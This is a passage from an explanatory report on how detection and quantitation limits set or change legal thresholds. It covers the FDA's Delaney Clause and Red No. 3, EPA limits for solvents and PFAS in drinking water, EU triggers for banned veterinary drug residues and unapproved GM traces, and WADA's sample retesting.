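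FDA's threshold of regulation, adopted in 1995, covers substances that may migrate into food from packaging or food-processing equipment. A company can ask FDA to exempt such a substance from the usual food additive approval if it would make up no more than 0.5 ppb of a person's diet. FDA assumes that people consume 3 kilograms of food and drink a day, so the limit is 1.5 micrograms a day.

FDA based the figure on the potency of known carcinogens. It wanted a level so low that, if an untested substance later turned out to cause cancer, the risk would probably still be negligible. A known carcinogen does not qualify. The rule therefore uses the discretion to decide what counts as an additive, which the *Monsanto* court recognised, and avoids the exception that the *Public Citizen* court refused. Better instruments also have much less effect under the rule, because finding a substance at 0.01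 ppb does not change its status.

Congress exempted all pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in July 1996 by passing the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed them from the definition of a food additive. The House vote was 417 to 0. By then the American Farm Bureau Federation had warned of a "Delaney disaster" for farmers, though EPA had made only three revocations final, according to Turner. Under the act, EPA must instead find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure, including from sources other than food. For carcinogens, the House committee interpreted this in its report as a lifetime risk of at most one in a million.

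Farmers and food companies got rid of an absolute ban. In return, environmental groups got a health standard for raw crops, for which EPA could previously weigh the risk of cancer against a pesticide's benefits. The act also requires an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data show it is unnecessary. A residue's legality now depends on a limit based on the health standard, not on whether drying or milling concentrates the residue.

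### Red No. 3

The act left the Delaney Clause in force for food additives, dyes and animal drugs. FDA applied the clause in October 2018, when it withdrew approval of six synthetic flavourings that had caused cancer in animals at high doses. The agency said at the time that the flavourings posed no risk to public health as companies used them.

Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye, took much longer. The 1960 law had let companies keep using existing dyes provisionally while scientists tested them, and FDA was still extending that permission for some uses of Red No. 3 in *Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates* (1985). Studies had linked the dye to tumours in rats. FDA wanted to know whether the dye caused them directly or by disturbing the thyroid gland. If it acted through the thyroid, there might be a dose too low to have any effect. The D.C. Circuit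 declined to rule on this in 1987 because FDA had not finished its review.

Flemming's claim that nobody could set a safe dose is weakest for a chemical that works indirectly. By the 1980s, as the court noted, the evidence suggested that substances that start cancer have no safe threshold, while those that only promote it do. The wording of the clause does not distinguish between them.

In 1990 the FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics and from drugs applied to the skin. But it had permanently approved the dye for food and swallowed medicines in 1969, and it left that approval in place for the next 35 years.

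The Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned FDA in 2022 to end this, and in January 2025 the agency revoked the remaining approvals because the Delaney Clause required it to. It did not claim to have found a danger to consumers. FDA said that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in people, and that people usually consume far less than the rats did.

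By FDA's own account, the ban will probably prevent few cancers, if any. Consumers also lose little, since manufacturers can use other colours. FDA gave food companies until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye and makers of swallowed drugs until 18 January 2028. In April 2025, it asked food companies to remove the dye sooner.

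## Drinking water limits when the health goal is zero

The Delaney Clause bars carcinogenic food additives in any amount. For tap water, Congress instead has EPA set an unenforceable health goal for each contaminant and a limit that water suppliers must meet. The goal is a concentration at which no known or expected harm occurs, with a margin of safety. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set the limit as close to the goal as is "feasible", taking the cost of treatment into account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants* (2022).

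For chemicals that are known or likely to cause cancer, EPA usually sets the health goal at zero because it assumes that the risk falls with the dose but that any dose carries some risk. Since no test can confirm that water contains none of a chemical, EPA bases the legal limit on what it considers feasible.

### How measurement sets the limit

EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) explains that the agency sets a limit by considering how much of the contaminant the best available treatment can remove, whether large city water systems can afford that treatment, and how small an amount laboratories can reliably measure.

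Under the U.S. Code (2017), EPA may set a numerical limit only if measuring the contaminant in water is economically and technologically feasible. Otherwise it must prescribe a treatment technique. EPA does this for acrylamide, a carcinogen that remains in some products that suppliers use to clarify water. A product may contain at most 0.05% acrylamide, and a supplier may add at most 1 ppm of the product. This adds at most 0.5 ppb of acrylamide to the water, and nobody has to test the water for it.

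For other contaminants, EPA works out a practical quantitation limit, the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure with acceptable precision and accuracy in routine work. If the health goal is zero and treatment is affordable, the enforceable limit normally equals the practical quantitation limit. If the goal is above the practical quantitation limit, the enforceable limit normally equals the goal, because laboratories can check compliance with it.

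EPA's method detection limit is specific to a single laboratory. To test drinking water for benzene, a laboratory must achieve a method detection limit of 0.5 ppb. With seven samples, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 ppb and a quantitation limit of 1.6 ppb. EPA's practical quantitation limit for benzene was 5 ppb, about three times higher, because it has to account for variation between laboratories as well as within them.

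### The limits of 1987

In 1987 EPA set limits for eight volatile organic chemicals, mostly solvents and industrial raw materials that had leaked into groundwater. For five of them, the limit was the practical quantitation limit.

| Chemical | Health goal | Enforceable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 0 | 5 ppb |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 0 | 5 ppb |
| 1,2-Dichloroethane | 0 | 5 ppb |
| Trichloroethylene | 0 | 5 ppb |
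| Vinyl chloride | 0 | 2 ppb |

Another of the eight, 1,1-dichloroethylene, has a goal of 7 ppb. Laboratories could measure that, so the limit is 7 ppb too.

Water with 4 ppb of benzene is legal, even though the goal is zero and a certified laboratory can easily detect the benzene. But measurements near the limit are imprecise. At concentrations below 10 ppb, a laboratory passes EPA's test if its result is within 40% of the true amount, so it can pass while reporting anything from 3 to 7 ppb for a sample that contains 5 ppb. Some commenters told EPA that limits so close to the lowest levels laboratories can measure reliably would be hard to apply, but EPA maintains that water systems have since applied them successfully.

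### Why the limits stay where they are

Laboratories can now measure these chemicals at much lower concentrations, but the limits have not changed. EPA based each limit partly on what laboratories could measure at the time, then fixed it as a number in a regulation. To change that number, EPA has to propose a new one, take public comments and analyse the costs again. By contrast, a pesticide residue without a tolerance can become illegal as soon as tests improve.

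Since 1996 the act has required EPA to review every drinking water regulation at least every six years and to revise it "as appropriate". A revision must maintain or increase health protection, so EPA cannot use the review to weaken a limit.

In each review, EPA looks for new evidence on health effects, measurement, treatment and how much of the contaminant is in the country's water. It also asks whether a revision would offer a meaningful opportunity to improve health protection, or to save money without reducing protection. A lower quantitation limit is not enough by itself to justify a revision. If laboratories can measure 0.5 ppb of a solvent but hardly any water contains between 0.5 and 5 ppb, lowering the drinking water limit from 5 to 0.5 ppb would achieve little.

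Trichloroethylene, a solvent for cleaning grease off metal, and tetrachloroethylene, the main dry-cleaning solvent, both have a goal of zero and a limit of 5 ppb. EPA set the limit for tetrachloroethylene in 1991. In its second review, published in March 2010, EPA estimated that laboratories could reliably measure either solvent at about 0.5 ppb, a tenth of the limit. Treatment was not an obstacle, and EPA thought tighter limits could bring a real gain in health, so it listed both regulations for revision.

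EPA decided in 2011 to regulate the two solvents in a single rule covering up to 16 carcinogenic volatile chemicals, but never finished it. The third review, published in January 2017, left out both solvents because that work was still pending. Both limits were apparently still 5 ppb in 2026. In December 2024 EPA ordered a phased ban on trichloroethylene under a different law. The ban may keep more of it out of groundwater but does not change the drinking water limit.

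Someone who drinks two litres of water a day containing 4 ppb of trichloroethylene takes in 8 micrograms a day. A limit of 0.5 ppb would reduce that to at most 1 microgram. Fixed limits give suppliers time to plan and build, but they also let an agency leave a known improvement unused for years, because the words "as appropriate" set no deadline for finishing a revision.

Better measurement would not lower the limit for arsenic. In 2001 EPA set the health goal at zero and found that laboratories could measure 3 ppb and that treatment could reach that level. It used a power Congress had given it in 1996 to set the limit at 10 ppb, because it judged that the benefits of a stricter limit would not justify the costs. To lower the limit, EPA would need cheaper treatment or evidence that arsenic does more harm than the agency assumed.

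### Four parts per trillion

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals. Manufacturers have used them in products such as stain-resistant carpets, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They break down very slowly and build up in the human body. In April 2024 EPA set its first national limits for PFAS in drinking water, measured in parts per trillion (ppt). The limit for the two best-known, PFOA and PFOS, is 4 ppt, or four grams in a million tonnes of water.

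| Chemical | Health goal | Practical quantitation limit | Enforceable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 0 | 4.0 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
| PFOS | 0 | 4.0 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
| PFHxS | 10 ppt | 3.0 ppt | 10 ppt |
| PFNA | 10 ppt | 4.0 ppt | 10 ppt |
| HFPO-DA ("GenX") | 10 ppt | 5.0 ppt | 10 ppt |

The rule also limits mixtures of the last three chemicals and a sixth, PFBS. A supplier divides the concentration of each chemical by the level that EPA considers safe and adds the results. The total must not exceed 1. Water with 8 ppt of PFHxS and 8 ppt of PFNA has a total of 1.6, so it exceeds the mixture limit even though each chemical is within its own limit.

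EPA set the goals for PFOA and PFOS at zero because it classed both as "likely" to cause cancer in people. For PFOA, it had evidence of kidney and testicular cancer in humans. The human evidence on PFOS was mixed, and EPA relied more on tumours in rats. It had previously called the evidence on PFOS only "suggestive", and raised the rating after its outside science advisers asked it to reconsider.

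Critics replied that the rats' liver tumours might arise through a process that does not matter in people, and that there was no evidence that PFOA damages genes. EPA answered that several processes could be at work and that a chemical does not have to damage genes to be a likely carcinogen. This answer supports calling PFOA a likely carcinogen more than it supports a goal of zero, since a chemical that causes cancer indirectly may have a safe dose, as toxicologists argued about Red No. 3. The dispute does not affect the present limit, because laboratories cannot reliably measure PFOA below 4.0 ppt. The limit would be the same if the goal were 1 or 3 ppt.

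The 4.0 figure comes from EPA's preparations for a national survey of unregulated contaminants. Between 2017 and 2019, several laboratories tested the methods and supplied data on the smallest amounts they could measure. EPA used the differences between their results to calculate a concentration that, with 95% confidence, capable analysts at 75% or more of laboratories could measure.

Of the 53 laboratories that applied to take part in the survey, 47 (89%) confirmed a reporting level of 2 ppt or lower with one of the approved methods. That is well above 75%, so EPA's choice of 4.0 ppt looks cautious. EPA took the result as evidence only that most laboratories can provide useful screening below 4.0 ppt. It maintained that nobody had yet shown that three-quarters of the country's laboratories could reliably quantify lower levels, and warned that a stricter standard might leave suppliers with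 fewer laboratories to choose from. If laboratories perform as well in routine work, a future six-year review could find a limit near 2 ppt feasible.

### What the water utilities objected to

Utilities usually aim well below a limit so that an ordinary fluctuation does not put them in violation. Many told EPA that they could not do this if the limit was also the lowest amount that laboratories could measure reliably, because utilities would not be able to tell how close they were to it. Some asked for a limit of 5.0 or 10.0 ppt instead.

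EPA replied that a margin for operators has no place in the legal test, which asks for the lowest feasible number. It also pointed out that the method of calculating compliance already includes a margin. A supplier is judged on its average over a year, and any result below 4.0 counts as zero. In this invented example, two suppliers test for PFOA four times a year:

| | Quarterly results (ppt) | Plain average | Average under the rule | Outcome |
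|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 7.0, 3.9, 3.0, 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | Complies |
| Supplier B | 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Violates |

Supplier A complies even though its water contains more PFOA over the year, because the rule counts each sample below 4.0 ppt as zero. This protects suppliers from expensive decisions based on unreliable readings, but it can produce odd results near 4.0 ppt.

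Readings below 4.0 ppt have other uses. An approved laboratory must show that its blanks contain less than a third of the reporting level, about 1.3 ppt, so it must be able to detect PFOA at that concentration even if it cannot measure it well. An operator who sees the readings rise from 2 towards 4 can replace a carbon filter before the supplier breaks the limit. The readings also help decide how often a supplier must test. *EPA Finalizes PFAS Drinking Water Rule* (2024), from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators, notes that the threshold for less frequent testing is half the limit, and that the comparison uses the laboratory's actual figure even when it is below the quantitation limit. EPA can reasonably use these imprecise readings to set testing schedules but not to judge compliance, because a mistaken reading may lead to a few extra tests in the first case and a new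 treatment plant in the second.

The utilities had a fair point that a plant manager cannot precisely control a contaminant that laboratories measure poorly. But the averaging rule gives them much of the leeway they asked for without raising the limit to 5.0 or 10.0 for everyone.

### Benefits, costs and who pays

Some commenters also argued that EPA had not properly considered suppliers' construction, labour and testing costs. EPA said that it had, and that it judges affordability by what large metropolitan systems can pay, based on a 1974 House committee report. A limit can therefore be legally feasible even if it is very expensive per household in a small town. Congress has provided $9 billion to address emerging contaminants such as PFAS, including $5 billion in grants for small or disadvantaged communities.

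EPA put the annual benefits of the whole rule at $1,549.40 million and the annual costs at $1,548.64 million, a difference of less than $1 million. It expected 9,614 fewer deaths and 29,858 fewer illnesses over the following decades. The cost estimate left out treatment for some of the less-studied chemicals, which EPA thought might add about 5%, or $77 million a year. If suppliers had to dispose of used filters as hazardous waste, costs would rise by 7%, or $108 million. Either addition would raise the calculated costs above the calculated benefits.

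EPA still concluded that the rule was worthwhile because of benefits it could not put a price on, including less damage to the immune and hormonal systems. The case for the rule therefore rests on those benefits rather than on the monetary estimates. The law requires EPA to consider such benefits, and it would be unreasonable to value them at nothing.

### The rule in late 2026

The 2024 rule gave suppliers until April 2027 to finish their first round of testing and until April 2029 to meet the limits. On 18 May 2026 EPA proposed to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let suppliers request two more years, until 2031, to meet them (*Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule*, 2026). The agency said many suppliers needed more time to test their water, arrange finance and build treatment plants. On the same day it proposed to remove the limits for PFHxS, PFNA, HFPO-DA and the mixtures.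 Neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026), so the 2024 requirements still applied.

The American Water Works Association and other utility groups challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in 2024. In September 2025 EPA, under a new administration, asked the court to strike down the limits it no longer wanted and leave those for PFOA and PFOS in place. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that EPA based this request on its failure to follow the act's procedures for public comment. The judges refused in January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (quoted in the National Law Review's *PFAS Drinking Water Rule Not Vacated (Yet)*, 2026).

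Much of the argument at the 18 September hearing was about whether EPA could propose to regulate a chemical and propose limits for it at the same time. EPA conceded that it had taken these steps in the wrong order for some of the PFAS, but the judges repeatedly asked how this had harmed the challengers. They also asked whether EPA can reverse a decision to regulate. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid To Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule* cites an earlier ruling by the same court, *NRDC v. Regan*, that restricts such reversals.

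The court had apparently not ruled by late November. A law firm's commentary in the National Law Review, *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, predicts that the limits for PFOA and PFOS, which were set by what laboratories can measure, will survive, but that the other three, which were set at health goals above zero, may not.

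## Banned drugs and unapproved genetically modified crops in EU imports

EPA based its limits for PFOA and PFOS on what American laboratories can reliably measure. The European Union did much the same for two bans that affect its food imports. One forbids residues of certain veterinary drugs in meat, seafood, honey and other animal products. The other forbids genetically modified (GM) crops that the EU has not approved. For years neither ban had a numerical limit, and a cargo that passed in one port could fail in another because laboratories tested in different ways.

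### Two drugs without a residue limit

Chloramphenicol is an antibiotic that doctors use against typhoid and other dangerous infections. In rare cases it causes aplastic anaemia, a sometimes fatal disease in which the bone marrow stops making blood cells.

For most veterinary drugs, the EU sets a maximum residue limit based on the amount a person could eat every day without harm. No expert body has set such an amount for chloramphenicol. *Chloramphenicol* (Wongtavatchai, McLean and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the evidence for an expert committee of FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO). The committee could not identify a dose too small to cause anaemia in people, and no laboratory animal develops the human disease. The committee also had evidence that the drug damages genes in living animals, so it thought it prudent to assume that any dose might cause cancer.

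The nitrofurans, another group of antibiotics, may also cause cancer and mutations. They break down quickly in an animal's body, so laboratories look for breakdown products that stay in the tissue for weeks. The EU banned both drugs in food animals. Because there was no limit, officials could reject or destroy a shipment over any residue.

### Shrimp from Asia

In August 2001, German health authorities found chloramphenicol in a shipment of Chinese shrimp. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 September 2001* (2001) required national governments to test every consignment of shrimp from China and Vietnam. It called for "appropriate" detection methods but did not specify how small an amount they had to detect. Five days later, Vietnam's Ministry of Aquatic Resources prohibited chloramphenicol in seafood production in its *Directive No. 07/2001/CT-BTS of September 24, 2001* (2001).

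The EU soon took similar measures against Indonesian and Pakistani seafood. Laboratories testing Vietnamese shrimp for chloramphenicol then found nitrofurans as well, and the European Commission added them to the tests in its *Commission Decision of 27 March 2002* (2002).

A gas chromatography method published in 1994 could detect chloramphenicol in prawns at 1 ppb. By 2004, instruments that combined liquid chromatography with two stages of mass spectrometry could detect 0.05 ppb. Wongtavatchai and colleagues analysed 47 measurements from EU food alerts on shrimp and other seafood. The median was 0.5 ppb and the highest was 34 ppb. About two-thirds were 1 ppb or lower, so the 1994 method would probably have found nothing in those samples.

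In August 2004 experts met in Bangkok to analyse the disruption to trade. Some exporters had temporarily lost their approval to sell to the EU. The resulting FAO/WHO report attributed the findings mainly to better detection methods, not to any increase in farmers' use of the drugs.

In December 2001, Olivier Hottlet, a Belgian seafood importer, complained in an article that the Commission had set no clear standard and had not specified what should happen to a shipment that failed. The article, *Does trace contamination at levels as low as 0.1 μg per kilogram*, is now on the website of the Global Seafood Alliance, an industry body. Belgium required 15 samples from a shipment of 1,200 to 3,200 cartons. The analysis cost about $120 per sample, or around $1,800 in total, and the container waited two to four weeks for the results.

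### From laboratory standard to legal trigger

The European Commission (2003) responded with minimum required performance limits (MRPLs), the concentrations that every official laboratory must be able to detect. It chose 0.3 ppb for chloramphenicol, about a thirtieth of the EU's default limit for pesticides, and 1 ppb for nitrofuran breakdown products. Later that year it added 2 ppb for malachite green, a dye that some fish farmers use against fungus. *Commission Decision of 22 December 2003* (European Commission, 2003) states that the Commission agreed this level with the EU's reference laboratories, national reference laboratories and member states.

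An MRPL set the minimum sensitivity required of a laboratory's test, but it did not specify what officials should do when a more sensitive test found 0.1 ppb. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 11 January 2005* (2005) settled this by making the MRPL the threshold for action on imports. A shipment at or above it was illegal, and the authorities had to order it destroyed or returned outside the EU.

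A shipment with residues below the MRPL, such as shrimp with 0.2 ppb of chloramphenicol, could enter the food chain, but officials kept a record of the finding. If they recorded four or more such results within six months for the same drug from the same origin, they had to report a possible pattern of misuse, which could lead the Commission to contact the exporting country.

The Commission justified the MRPL by the practical limits of testing, not by evidence that 0.3 ppb was safe. It called the MRPL the average limit above which a detection is "methodologically meaningful". At the Bangkok workshop, FAO/WHO had suggested setting action levels that took the toxic risk into account, instead of relying on the detection limit.

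### Lower triggers from 2022

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* set new "reference points for action" for both imports and food produced in the EU. Laboratories had three years to prepare.

| Substance | MRPL used as the trigger from 2005 | Reference point from 28 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol | 0.3 ppb | 0.15 ppb |
| Each nitrofuran breakdown product | 1 ppb | 0.5 ppb |
| Malachite green and its breakdown product | 2 ppb | 0.5 ppb |

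Dutch officials found an average of 0.25 ppb of chloramphenicol in a set of 50 shrimp samples. Shrimp at that level could have failed testing in a well-equipped laboratory in 2001, would have passed from 2005, and would have failed everywhere from late 2022.

The regulation makes further tightening likely. The Commission must set reference points at the lowest level that official laboratories can achieve, and review them regularly as methods improve. Where the health evidence is inconclusive, the levels must be low enough to "stimulate improvement" in testing. But as with the EU's pesticide limits, the reference points change only when the Commission amends them.

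Food with residues below the reference point remains legal, but the authorities must investigate any confirmed residue to determine whether somebody used the drug illegally. Laboratories must therefore be able to detect residues below the reference point. In Vienna, the Austrian food safety agency AGES tests about 1,600 samples a year for chloramphenicol.

The EU's reference laboratories also publish minimum performance requirements for banned drugs that have no reference point. Their guidance, EURL (2025), warns that these figures "should by no means be considered as enforcement limits". The warning is understandable, because the 2005 decision turned figures of that kind into enforcement limits.

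### Does a residue prove illegal use?

The case against a farmer or exporter depends on inferring that the residue came from a banned drug. As laboratories became able to detect smaller amounts, they began to find the same molecules from other sources.

Laboratories detect nitrofurazone, one of the nitrofurans, by testing for its breakdown product, semicarbazide. Hanekamp and Wijnands describe how semicarbazide also gets into food from glass jars. Manufacturers used azodicarbonamide to foam the plastic seals in the lids, and heat turned some of it into semicarbazide, which passed into the food. Bleaching and some kinds of drying could also produce semicarbazide.

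Semicarbazide also occurs naturally in shellfish. From December 2004 Belgium had laboratories test whole prawns, including the shells, which was unusual in other countries. It later reported a rise in positive results for freshwater prawns that no other European country saw. Belgian researchers then raised the same species without nitrofurazone and found semicarbazide in the shells and 0.5 ppb of it in the meat. Other species caught in the wild had up to 12.6 ppb in their shells.

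Jaap Hanekamp and two co-authors recounted this in the Global Aquaculture Advocate (2011). One co-author was president of an alliance of seafood importers, but the EU has since accepted their main point. According to the current European Commission regulation, semicarbazide occurs naturally in crayfish and forms during the processing of products such as gelatine, whey concentrates and milk powder. In those foods it counts against the producer only if the laboratory also finds a breakdown product of another nitrofuran.

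This exception protects honest producers, but the test can no longer catch milk powder from a farmer who uses only nitrofurazone, because the only residue is semicarbazide. The exception also covers crayfish but not prawns. The 0.5 ppb found in the drug-free prawns was below the old trigger of 1 ppb but is equal to the new one.

Chloramphenicol also has a natural source, a soil bacterium. In the early 1950s the group that discovered the drug tested soil from 91 sites and found none, but its method could not detect less than 50 ppb. The 2004 committee considered it "highly unlikely" that soil naturally contained detectable amounts, but noted that nobody had checked with modern instruments. Hanekamp and his co-authors report that researchers later found 0.1 to 450 ppb in wild plants from Mongolia and Utah and in a herbal mixture from Dutch shops. The highest figure is 3,000 times the current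 trigger for animal products.

An animal could therefore pick up chloramphenicol from plants, although this does not show that the Asian shrimp did. Other evidence points to deliberate use. A researcher who tested honey on the Belgian market found chloramphenicol in 31 of 40 Chinese samples and in no sample known to come from elsewhere. The committee also thought that residues from the years when the drug was legal could not explain the 2002 findings, because the drug usually disappears from the environment within months.

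A tiny residue can also come from illegal treatment timed to avoid detection. The committee estimated that residues take from 15 days to well over 30 to fall reliably below 1 ppb. If a test can't detect residues below that level, a farmer could treat animals illegally, wait a month and probably pass. A more sensitive test makes this harder, but it also finds more traces that farmers didn't cause.

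### Hanekamp's critique and EFSA's answer

Hanekamp's main objection, set out in Hanekamp and Calabrese (2014), is that experts lacked the data to set a safe dose of chloramphenicol, and that Europe "expediently translated" this as dangerous at any dose. Under the minimum required performance limit (MRPL), the strictness of the ban then depended on what the available instruments could detect.

There is good evidence that the traces did little harm. In 1993 the international committee concluded that if people took in about as much chloramphenicol from residues as from eye drops, the number of anaemia cases would not noticeably change. In 2004 it estimated that even people who ate a lot of contaminated seafood took in less than a tenth of the amount the body absorbs from eye drops. But the committee was concerned about evidence of genetic damage as well as missing data.

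Hanekamp and Wijnands proposed a fixed level of 0.5 ppb for banned drugs, so that better instruments would no longer make the rule stricter. They drew on the work behind the FDA's threshold for packaging chemicals. But that threshold does not cover known carcinogens, and the FDA designed it for accidental traces, not for residues of a drug that somebody may have used illegally. Their legal argument is weaker. They claim that a European court declared zero-risk policies unlawful, but the passage they quote sets out the argument of Pfizer, the drug company that lost the case.

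The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the Commission, developed a method for checking whether a reference point protects health. For a drug that may damage genes, the method starts from a daily intake of 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 0.15 micrograms for a person who weighs 60 kilograms. If that person eats 300 grams of the food a day, this intake corresponds to a concentration of 0.5 ppb in the food. A test would then be sensitive enough if it could detect the drug at 0.5 ppb or less.

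EFSA decided that chloramphenicol, the nitrofurans and malachite green each needed a fuller assessment. In 2014 it concluded that food containing chloramphenicol at or below 0.3 ppb was unlikely to cause aplastic anaemia or to harm the liver or reproduction. It could not assess the cancer risk because it lacked the data. The Commission cited EFSA's uncertainties about chloramphenicol and the nitrofurans as a reason to improve the tests and enforce the lowest possible concentrations.

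EFSA's conclusion supports Hanekamp on anaemia but does not settle his disagreement with the Commission about cancer. Halving the trigger reduces a risk that nobody has measured and that may be close to zero. The better reason for a low trigger is that it makes illegal use harder to hide, and officials can investigate a small residue for that purpose without destroying the food.

### Maize dust in soybeans

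The ban on unapproved GM crops caused problems because countries approve these crops at different speeds. American farmers could plant a new type of GM maize while the EU was still assessing it. Some dust from this maize remained in trucks, silos and ships and mixed with soybeans later sent to Europe, where farmers rely on imported soy to feed their animals.

In 2009, European ports refused close to 200,000 tonnes of American soy because it contained traces of GM maize dust. Two of the maize types involved, MON 88017 and MIR604, were legal in the United States. The EU approved both before the end of the year, so a cargo that was illegal in the summer could then have entered legally.

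EU law allowed no unapproved GM material in food or feed, but it did not set out how to test for traces of it. According to the European Commission, laboratories sampled products differently and used different rules to interpret the results, so they could disagree about whether the same product was legal.

### The technical zero of 0.1%

In June 2011 the Commission adopted Regulation 619/2011, which sets the technical zero, below which unapproved GM material in animal feed counts as absent, at 0.1% by mass. It applies to a crop only under these conditions:

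- A country outside the EU has approved the crop.
- The developer has applied for EU approval, and the application has been pending for more than three months.
- EFSA has not found that the crop is likely to harm health or the environment at levels below 0.1%.
- The EU's reference laboratory has validated and published a method for measuring it, and laboratories can obtain certified reference material to check their results.

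The technical zero also covers older GM crops whose EU approval has expired, since some of their seed may still circulate. A crop whose developer never applied to the EU gets no allowance. In 2009, European laboratories found a discontinued Canadian GM flax in food. The regulation would not have helped the flax's importers, because nobody had applied for EU approval of it.

The 0.1% figure comes from the reference laboratory, which considers no lower level when it validates a method. It is also the lowest level at which official laboratories get satisfactorily similar results. A single laboratory may detect smaller amounts, but others may not be able to reproduce its finding. EFSA's opinion can exclude a crop from the technical zero, but the figure is the same for every crop and is not calculated from risk.

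Sampling is one reason smaller amounts cause disagreement. Suppose one soybean in every thousand in a well-mixed cargo is an unapproved GM bean. A sample of 1,000 beans has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 beans, which weighs about 2 kilograms, contains 10 on average, but more than a quarter of samples that size will have fewer than 7 or more than 13. In a real ship the beans and dust are not well mixed, so the differences between samples can be larger.

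Measurement adds its own error, so the regulation requires a laboratory to subtract its measurement uncertainty from the result before comparing it with 0.1%. If the uncertainty is 0.05 percentage points, a reading of 0.14% becomes 0.09% and the feed is legal. In practice, officials can act only when a reading is well above 0.1%, which in this example means above 0.15%.

The Commission limited the regulation to feed because most imported commodities likely to contain GM material go to feed, where the risk to trade was greater. This reason is economic and does not imply that the same trace is more dangerous in food. The distinction is awkward for soy, because one cargo may produce both meal for animals and oil for people.

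### Too low or too high?

Grain traders and feed manufacturers complained that the 0.1% limit was too low to solve their problem. An exporter might measure 0.08% at loading and have another sample exceed the limit on arrival, so exporters still had to keep crops apart almost as carefully as before. Traders were used to a limit nine times higher, because the EU requires a GM label on food or feed only when an approved GM crop makes up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Food companies still had no allowance for unapproved crops.

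Environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, opposed the change because it let unapproved crops into the food chain. They had a point about the wording of the ban, because the 2011 rule allowed a 50,000-tonne cargo of soybeans to contain nearly 50 tonnes of an unapproved GM variety before EFSA had finished assessing it. They also feared that the industry would then press for a larger allowance and for its extension to food.

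The traders were probably right that the rule would prevent only some refusals. But the Commission could defend 0.1% as the level below which laboratories disagree, while for 0.5% or 0.9% it would have had to argue openly that some unapproved material was acceptable. The environmental groups' fear has not come true so far, since the Commission still lists the technical zero as 0.1% and limits it to feed. Unlike the drug regulation, the GM regulation does not require the Commission to lower this level as laboratories improve.

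### Plants that no test can identify

Older genetic engineering usually adds a stretch of foreign DNA, which a laboratory can test for. New genomic techniques, such as gene editing, can instead change a few letters of a plant's own DNA. A laboratory that knows where to look can find the change, but it cannot always tell whether it was engineered or arose through natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules cover such plants, so inspectors had to enforce a ban on unapproved ones even though tests could not always prove a violation.

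In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law that would divide these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants would be exempt from most GM rules, although seed bags would need a label and organic farmers could not use the plants. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or to produce an insecticide would not qualify for Category 1.

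All other plants made with these techniques would fall into category 2 and still need approval and labels. Their developers would normally have to supply a test that identifies the plant. If a developer can show that no such test is possible, regulators may adapt the requirement.

The agreed text would not apply until two years after it enters into force, so the older GM rules still govern imports in late 2026. Even under the new law, a category 1 plant would be exempt only after the authorities had verified its status. If a trader imported an edited crop without this verification, an inspector might have to prove the violation from breeding and seed records, because even a more sensitive instrument could not distinguish the crop's DNA from that of a natural mutant.

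## Retesting athletes' samples and setting minimum reporting levels

Anti-doping officials have an easier task than EU inspectors, who may never be able to prove how a change in a plant's DNA came about. The officials only have to show that a banned substance was in an athlete's sample, and the athlete then has to explain how it got there.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the anti-doping rules for Olympic sports. Its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the strict liability of earlier editions, under which athletes are responsible for any prohibited substance found in their samples, whether or not they meant to take it. "Any reported quantity" is a violation, unless WADA has set a numerical limit for that substance. In individual sports, an athlete who tests positive at a competition automatically loses the result. Fault affects only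 the ban, which starts at four years for a drug such as an anabolic steroid and can be reduced to nothing.

Two figures affect how small a quantity laboratories report. The minimum required performance level is the concentration that every accredited laboratory must be able to detect, much like the EU's MRPL for drug residues in food. Laboratories with better equipment report smaller amounts too, so this level does not protect athletes. The minimum reporting level protects them because a laboratory does not report a positive test if it estimates the concentration to be below that level. WADA has set reporting levels only for certain substances. For most of the others, the rule becomes stricter whenever laboratories get better at detecting them.

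### Keeping urine for ten years

The International Olympic Committee has stored all samples from the summer Games since 2004, according to *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results* (2021). Laboratories can therefore test old samples with new methods.

The IOC began retesting samples from the 2012 London Games before the 2016 Rio Games, and the newly founded International Testing Agency (ITA) took over the work in 2018. The programme closed in 2020 because the rules allowed only eight years to bring a case. The limit is ten years for samples collected in 2015 or later, according to the ITA's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

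The most productive new method was testing for long-term metabolites. The body turns a steroid into several other compounds, called metabolites, which leave in the urine at different speeds. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* explains that the best metabolite to test for is the one that remains longest, even if there is very little of it.

Suppose a dose produces two metabolites. The first starts at 100 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) of urine and halves every 12 hours. The second starts at only 1 ng/mL but halves every five days. A laboratory that can detect 0.1 ng/mL will find the first for five days and the second for nearly 17. Lowering the detection limit tenfold adds less than two days for the first metabolite and almost 17 for the second.

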